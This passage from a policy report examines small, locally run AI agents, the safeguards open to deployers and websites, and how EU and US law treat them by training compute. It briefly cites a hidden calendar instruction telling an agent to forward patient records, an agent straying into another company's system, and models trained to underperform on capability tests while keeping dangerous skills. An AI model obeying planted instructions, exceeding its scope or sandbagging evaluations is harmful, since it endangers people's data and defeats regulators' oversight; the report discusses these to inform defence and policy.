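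Tool limits reduce the damage from instructions that the owner never gave. A clinic might let an agent read its appointment calendar but not send email. If a calendar entry contains hidden text telling the agent to forward patient records, the agent cannot do it. These limits don't restrain the owner, who chooses the tools. A stalker can give an agent the tools both to collect someone's personal details and to send them.

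Coding agents are harder to restrict this way, because a terminal is a single tool that can do almost anything on a computer. Forbidding the terminal would make the agent nearly useless, so the deployer has to limit what it can reach, for instance by keeping passwords off the machine and blocking connections to all but a few websites.

Li and colleagues' results show how much a careful deployer can gain from testing and review. About 28 of every 100 patches that their best 4B student submitted were correct. Suppose a project's tests reject 80% of the wrong patches and none of the correct ones. The reviewer then receives about 42 patches, 14 of them wrong. If the reviewer catches nine out of ten wrong patches, the project accepts about 29 patches, of which one or two are wrong. Without the tests, the same reviewer would have to read all 100 patches and would let through about seven wrong ones,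 and with neither tests nor review, the project would accept all 72 wrong patches.

These figures assume that the reviewer catches bugs the tests miss as often as any other bugs. Subtle bugs are hard for both tests and reviewers to catch, so the real result would be worse. The division of labour still makes sense because tests cost little to rerun and reviewers' time is expensive.

Someone building a phishing site can review and test an agent's code as thoroughly as an honest developer would, to make sure the site looks convincing and saves every stolen password. A fraudster can likewise try ten invented claims before sending two thousand. Testing and review therefore make malicious deployers more effective, while sandboxes and tool limits mostly don't protect their victims.

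In its notes on Inkling, NVIDIA similarly tells deployers to add human oversight, content filters, rate limits and monitoring. These measures work better against misuse when the person who sets up an agent is not the person who uses it. A company that runs a small model on its own server can keep records and prevent employees from changing the sandbox, so a dishonest employee faces many of the same obstacles as a customer of a hosted model. The safeguards do little to prevent misuse when the same person sets up and uses the agent, as usually happens on a personal laptop.

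### What websites and other targets can do

A website can accept or reject a request without identifying which model sent it, or whether a person did. Defences at the target therefore work the same way whether the requests come from a laptop, a data centre or a group of people. Vehent notes that attackers' cost per target is falling fast, while the cost of investigating each alert has not changed. This favours defences that block an action outright over those that raise an alert for someone to investigate.

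The most basic defence is to check on every request whether the user is allowed to see the requested record. If a bank customer opens loan application 1001 and then changes the number in the request to 1002, the server should confirm who the customer is and refuse, because the second application belongs to someone else. Vehent recommends checking identity, role and ownership on every sensitive query. Unlike most defences against automation, this check doesn't inconvenience honest customers.

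#### Rate limits and proof of identity

A rate limit caps how much one user can do in a given time. If an aid website accepts r claims per account per day, a person who wants to submit N claims in d days needs

N / (r × d) accounts.

If each account can file five claims a day, the fraudster with two thousand invented claims needs 40 accounts to finish in ten days. At 10 cents per fake account, that adds $4 to the cost of the fraud. If opening an account requires proof of identity, and a stolen identity costs $50, it adds $2,000. The strength of a rate limit therefore depends on how well the service checks who can open an account. Limits on each internet address are similarly weak against someone who uses many addresses. The requests to the South Korean banks came from dozens of addresses across several countries.

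Requiring proof of identity also has serious drawbacks. Flood victims may have lost their papers. The website has to store or process copies of passports and other documents, which gives thieves another reason to attack it. People with good reason to stay anonymous, such as those hiding from a violent partner, may not apply. Even a check that wrongly rejects 1% of genuine applicants would turn away 1,000 out of 100,000.

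Cryptographers have designed credentials that could reduce the loss of privacy. A trusted body, such as a government office, would check a person's identity once. The person could then prove to a website that they are real and have not already registered, without revealing their name. But someone still has to issue the credentials fairly, and a person who obtained one honestly could sell it. The credential would also prove only that a person is responsible for the account, not whether that person or their agent is filling in the form.

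This may be enough for the aid website, which needs to confirm that a victim exists, whether or not the victim uses an agent. The operators of a dating site or patient forum might want to confirm that a human is writing, which is much harder. Agents such as GUI-Owl, which tap through an app as a person does, leave fewer signs of automation than an ordinary script.

#### Room for legitimate automation

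The charity worker registering 2,000 flood victims faces the same limit as the fraudster. At five claims a day, registering them all through one account would take 400 days. Raising the limit for everyone would also help the fraudster.

The website could instead check that the charity is real and give it a separate account for automated use. The account might allow 2,000 registrations through a single form during one week, with no access to other people's claims. If something looked wrong, the website could suspend the account without affecting anyone else. The charity could use any model it liked, including one on its own laptop. But it would have to prove its identity and wait for approval, which might be difficult for a volunteer group formed the day after the flood.

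Automated accounts need tight limits because attackers steal them, as they did in the ConnectWise attack. According to Vehent, Google Cloud's report for the first half of 2026 attributed 83% of breaches to compromised identities. Vehent advises organisations to list every account that a program uses and give each one only the access it needs. An attacker who stole the charity's account could submit false registrations until the website detected the misuse, but could not read anyone's bank details.

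Blocking all automation would be simpler, but it would stop a lot of useful work. Much of the traffic in the ConnectWise attack was labeled as coming from Python's standard web tools or from curl, a common download program. Many harmless scripts have the same labels, and an attacker can change a label in seconds, so blocking by label would stop honest programmers more reliably than attackers.

Some blocking is happening anyway. The Batch's *Kimi K3 Redraws the Open Frontier* reports that Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, is moving to block crawlers, the programs that copy web pages in bulk. AI companies use crawlers to collect training data, but search engines, archives and researchers depend on them too. Stricter blocks could also shut out disabled people who use agents to fill in forms.

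People who run small agents at home for honest reasons may lose the most if websites become stricter. A large provider could vouch for its agents, and websites could agree to let them in because the provider would investigate complaints. No company can vouch for a local agent in this way, because none knows what it is doing. If websites admitted only agents backed by a known company, a user who chose a local model for privacy would have to give up that privacy to use it online, or go back to filling in forms by hand.

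## What do current laws require of those who train, release and run small agents?

Current AI laws place few duties on people who train or publish a small agent, because the strictest rules apply only to models trained with enormous amounts of computing. People who run one face more legal restrictions, since laws against hacking and fraud apply whatever software they use.

The European Union's AI Act bases its main threshold on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Above 10²⁵ operations, the law presumes that a model is among the most capable available and poses "systemic risk". Its provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. California's 2025 law on frontier models uses a threshold ten times higher.

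Compute has a practical advantage as a trigger, which is that a company can estimate it before the model exists. Tests of dangerous skills have to wait until there is a model to test. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) accept two kinds of estimate. A company can multiply the number of chips by their speed, the training time and the share of their capacity in use. For a dense language model, it can instead use

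C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens the model trains on. The 6 arises because each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model reads a token, and about four more when training works out how to adjust it.

### How much compute does a small agent take?

Li and colleagues trained their 8B student for five rounds of 512 attempts, with at most 64,000 tokens per attempt, or about 164 million tokens in all. The student went through each round's attempts three times, so it trained on at most 490 million tokens. The formula gives

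6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (4.9 × 10⁸) ≈ 2.4 × 10¹⁹ operations.

The EU threshold is about 420,000 times higher. Yet this small amount of training nearly quadrupled the student's score on SWE-bench Verified.

Nearly all the compute behind the finished agent went into training the general model that Li and colleagues started from. Qwen's technical report lists about 36 trillion training tokens for that family of models, which comes to 1.7 × 10²⁴ operations for the 8B model. The agent's total compute, including that training, is still only about a sixth of the threshold.

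The table gives similar estimates for two other agents. The estimates assume that H100 chips ran at half their top speed, as in one of the Commission's examples, and that nanoswe's $285 of computing was rented at $2 an hour.

| Training | Operations | Share of the EU threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues' 8B agent, DAgger only | 2.4 × 10¹⁹ | 1/420,000 |
| nanoswe's 2.8B agent, from scratch | 2.5 × 10²⁰ | 1/40,000 |
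| DeepSWE (32B), reinforcement learning only | 1.6 × 10²² | 1/600 |
| The general model behind the 8B agent | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 1/6 |
| The general model behind DeepSWE | 6.9 × 10²⁴ | 7/10 |

A dense model trained on 36 trillion tokens crosses the threshold at about 46 billion parameters. A home graphics card can hold a model with about 35 billion, so the threshold happens to fall just above the small models. A developer could push a small model over it by training on much more text. Sparse models such as Inkling 2 Mini are further below it, because they use only a few of their parameters for each token.

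These sums leave out the computation needed to compare each token with all the earlier ones, which could roughly double the figure for Li and colleagues at the full 64,000 tokens. They also leave out running the two models to produce the attempts, which would probably add less than a fifth. The Commission would count the computation used to produce the attempts towards the threshold if they stayed private, including those the researchers threw away. If a trainer uses recordings that anyone can download, the computation used to produce them doesn't count.

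The Commission also excludes the compute used to train the teacher, which is the largest omission. Distillation therefore lets a student benefit from a great deal of compute that is not counted in its total. The total also leaves out anything done after release, such as a user running an agent five times on every task.

### Does modifying a model make someone its provider?

The European Commission (2025) treats someone who modifies somebody else's model as the provider of a new one only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rough test, the modification has to use more than a third of the compute used to train the original.

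A third of the 8B model's original training compute is 5.8 × 10²³ operations, about 24,000 times what Li and colleagues used. When modifiers cannot find out or estimate the original compute, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for models that pose systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for those that don't. DeepSWE's training, which took six days on 64 chips, would reach about half of the lower threshold.

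The European Commission defends a relative test by arguing that the same change takes more compute on a larger model, so a fixed limit would treat modifiers of large and small models differently. It acknowledges that few modifications qualify today. Its *General FAQ* presents this as an advantage, because most people who adapt a model do not take on a provider's duties.

But compute is a poor measure of how much a modification changes a model. Normann, Happe and colleagues more than doubled their Linux agent's success rate with final training runs that cost about $121. That is a significant change in capability by any ordinary standard, but the training probably used thousands of times less compute than the one-third threshold. The threshold is only indicative and the guidelines are not legally binding, so the Commission or a court could decide such a case differently.

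Becoming a provider would add few safety duties. Someone who modified a model would have to document the change, describe the new training data and respect copyright. They would have to test for misuse only if the original model was already in the systemic-risk class.

### What must the publisher of an open model do?

A lower threshold, 10²³ operations, roughly marks out general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks. The general models in the table are well above this threshold, while nanoswe's agent is about 400 times below it by the estimate above. That agent has no safety training, but it probably falls outside these rules altogether because it is small and does one kind of work.

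Providers of general-purpose models normally have to keep technical documentation for the authorities and give other documentation to companies that build on their models. Providers based outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. Providers of open models are exempt from all three duties if their models pose no systemic risk, but they must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data.

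To qualify for the exemption, an open release must make public the weights, the model's design and information about its use, and must let anyone use, change and share the model without paying. A release does not qualify if its licence allows only research use or requires large companies to buy a separate licence. The provider may still check users' identities for security, and may prohibit particularly dangerous uses if the restriction is proportionate and fair. A fraudster working at home can ignore such a prohibition, even if honest companies obey it.

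The Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk even if its training used fewer than 10²⁵ operations, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. The model must have capabilities or impact equivalent to those of the most advanced models, and that standard rises as the best models improve. A small model that matches the best models of six to twelve months earlier would therefore usually not qualify on capability.

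A small model that many people use could qualify more easily on impact. But the Act's criteria include the number of registered users, and people who download a model and run it at home don't have to register.

### What changed in 2026

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act in July, mainly to postpone and simplify some of its rules. The requirements for high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, were due to apply from August 2026 but will now apply from 2 December 2027, or from 2 August 2028 where the AI is a safety component in certain regulated products. The amendment kept the 10²⁵ threshold and the main duties of model providers.

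The European Commission gained the power to fine providers of general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. FEDIL, a business federation in Luxembourg, warns its members not to mistake the postponements for a general slowdown in enforcement. Providers have until August 2027 to bring models into compliance if they were on the EU market before 2 August 2025, as was the 8B model that Li and colleagues started from. Newer models, including Qwen3.8-27B and Inkling 2 Mini, have no grace period.

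The amendment also added two bans that apply regardless of compute. Since 2 December, the Act has prohibited AI systems that produce sexual images of children, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. Providers may not release a system intended to make such images, or one that foreseeably produces them "without requiring significant technical modification" and lacks adequate safeguards. Deployers may not use any system to make them.

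These bans can apply even to very small models. Puri notes that DeepNude, an early app that generated fake nude pictures, was built on a lightweight model that could run on ordinary hardware. It is less clear how the bans apply to a general image model with open weights whose refusals a user can easily train away. The regulation does not specify how much work makes a modification "significant". It does let the corrective measures considered reasonable after a report of misuse depend on how the provider distributes the system, including through open-source releases.

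### The argument over compute thresholds

In a position paper published in January 2026, Puri argues that rules based on compute leave serious gaps. As part of the evidence, Puri surveyed more than 5,000 open models on a public leaderboard and tracked how large a model had to be to reach several average scores across six tests. The size needed for a score of 35% fell about tenfold in a year. Puri acknowledges that some developers may have tuned their models to the tests, and the best model on the leaderboard scored only 52%.

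Other evidence comes from experiments with people. In one that Puri cites, open models with as few as 7 billion parameters were more politically persuasive than a human control group. In another, people identified fake faces made by a model with under a billion parameters only about 60% of the time. These studies are more informative than the paper's crime figures, such as the $2.9 billion that Americans lost to business email scams in 2023. Crime reports rarely identify which models the criminals used.

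Puri estimates how much computing power past disinformation and fraud campaigns would need. Ten V100s, an older data-centre chip, would cover even the highest estimates, and all ten cost a few thousand dollars second-hand. One of the campaigns consisted of roughly 50,000 to 100,000 automated posts about Brexit, so a harmful campaign doesn't have to be very large.

Puri argues against lowering the thresholds. Puri compared the harmful campaigns with five ordinary uses of AI, including predicting protein shapes and transcribing customer service calls. Every ordinary use needed more computing power than any of the campaigns, so a limit low enough to stop the campaigns would stop the ordinary work first.

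That comparison concerns the chips people use to run AI, so it is a more direct argument against tighter chip controls than against a lower training threshold. But the same problem arises with training. One of the Commission's examples is a language model with only 600 million parameters that took 1.3 × 10²³ operations to train. If the threshold were low enough to cover the DAgger training of the 8B agent, that much smaller model would exceed it by a factor of more than 5,000.

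Supporters of a high threshold can reply that it is meant to put the most expensive duties on the companies with the most capable models, which can afford them, and to spare everyone else. Shen and colleagues built a 32B coding agent for about $2,000 in data and training. A formal risk assessment by outside experts could easily cost more than that, and a university group required to commission one might stop publishing its models.

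Testing the largest models can also give early warning about small ones. If small models take six to twelve months to catch up, the tests a company must run on its frontier model today indicate roughly what people may be able to do at home next year. Software companies and banks could use that time to prepare. However, the Act doesn't require anyone to respond to the warning once a small model catches up.

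Puri answers two other objections. The first is that compute limits at least prevent harmful campaigns from growing. Puri agrees for threats such as mass surveillance, where more computing means more harm, but doubts that this holds for disinformation or the design of a deadly pathogen. The second is that companies will protect themselves out of self-interest. Puri replies that surveys show many of them struggling to do so because they lack money or expertise, or because nothing requires them to try.

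### Can the United States restrict the supply?

Two American measures could slow the arrival of new small models. One is a crackdown on unauthorised distillation, which means training a model on a closed model's outputs without the provider's permission. The other is a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 and concerns Chinese companies that use advanced chips remotely, in data centres abroad, instead of importing them.

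The chip rule matters because Chinese companies make many of the best open models. The largest, such as Moonshot's, don't fit on a laptop, but small models are trained on the outputs of large open ones. If the rule led to fewer new large open models, small models would probably improve more slowly.

Neither measure is likely to affect someone who trains a small agent from what is already available. Li and colleagues used an open-weight teacher, so they didn't need a closed provider's permission. They trained on four data-centre GPUs, which is not a significant amount of computing power. Running the finished agent takes even less, and Puri points out that the United States does not restrict exports of the chips in Apple's laptops.

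Neither measure can recall the models and public trajectory collections that people have already downloaded, and some of those collections come from closed models. A government could forbid companies to use a model distilled without permission. A bank or hospital would probably comply, but a criminal would have no reason to.

### What is the deployer responsible for?

Someone who files two thousand invented claims commits fraud whether a person, a script or an 8B model fills in the forms. Laws against unauthorised access, such as the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in the United States and the Computer Misuse Act in Britain, work the same way. A person who tells an agent to break into a bank's server can't escape liability by arguing that the model chose the commands.

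The law is harder to apply to accidents. Suppose a programmer asks an agent to look for weaknesses on the programmer's own server, but the agent follows a link and breaks into another company's system. Computer-misuse offences generally require the person to have known or intended that the access was unauthorised, so the programmer may have committed no crime. The other company could still sue for negligence, and a court would then consider whether the programmer had taken reasonable care, for example by running the agent in a sandbox. The safeguards that Li and colleagues recommend could therefore help prevent such accidents and also protect an honest deployer in court.

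Product liability applies to manufacturers and sellers, not to people who only use a product. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, counts software as a product. An injured person has to show that a defect in the product caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A student who publishes a small agent as a hobby is therefore probably exempt, while a company that builds the same agent into an app and sells it can be liable if a defect in the agent causes harm.

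In February 2025, the AI Act also began requiring organisations that use AI to see that their staff understand it. Since the July 2026 amendment, they have to support their staff's understanding but need not guarantee any particular level. A public agency that uses a small agent to decide who qualifies for aid will have much heavier duties once the high-risk rules apply, because those rules depend on how the model is used, not on its size.

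However, the Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. Someone at home who uses AI to make an intimate image of a neighbour may therefore fall outside the new ban on use, in which case prosecutors would have to rely on ordinary criminal law.

Enforcing any of these laws depends on finding the person responsible. A hosting provider's records can help investigators do that, but with a local agent they have to work from the records of the website or bank it targeted, or from the suspect's own computer. If the suspect lives in another country, investigators also need that country's cooperation.

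### What could replace or supplement compute?

Puri favours rules that consider a model's abilities and possible uses as well as its compute. Regulators would test models for skills such as deception or hacking, then review those that score highly and possibly restrict access to them. Puri warns that tests go out of date quickly and that a dishonest developer could train a model to do badly on them while keeping the dangerous skill. A regulator would need enough technical staff to keep up with both problems.

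Small models are also harder to regulate because there are so many modified versions. A regulator could test the general models from a few large developers, but could hardly test every student model that somebody trains for a few hundred dollars. It could partly address this by requiring developers to test a deliberately altered version before release, as Thinking Machines did voluntarily for its larger models. That would give some idea of what a determined user could get the model to do, though perhaps not of what they could do with a training method that appears a year later.

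Another approach would put duties on the companies that distribute models or rent out computers. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report when those customers train large, potentially dangerous models. This could restore some visibility when people rent GPUs. It would not cover anyone with a suitable computer at home, and a reporting rule for large models would not cover a training run as small as the one Li and colleagues needed.

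The law could also require websites that host model files to remove dangerous ones. Under the Commission's guidelines, a model's provider is the person who developed and uploaded it, not the website hosting it. If websites were responsible, regulators would deal with a few companies instead of thousands of uploaders. But cautious websites might delete useful security tools, and people would share the removed files elsewhere. The ARTEX scaffold, for example, continued to spread after its developer withdrew it.

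The European Parliament and EU governments chose to regulate use when they approved the new bans on intimate images, as they had with the earlier rules on high-risk uses. This approach does the least harm to honest users, because a charity, for example, can register flood victims with any model it chooses. The objection is that a ban on use is often enforced only after someone has been harmed, and only if the authorities can find the person who caused the harm.

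Some of Puri's other suggestions don't depend on controlling models. Governments could teach people to recognise AI scams, make incidents easier to report and guard the laboratory materials that an attacker would need for a biological weapon. Filters and hidden marks in AI-generated content could help too, but a script for a phone scam can look much like one for an ordinary sales call, and users who have a model's weights can often turn these protections off. Public education and better incident reporting would also help against scams that don't involve AI, but they would need funding to work on a large scale.
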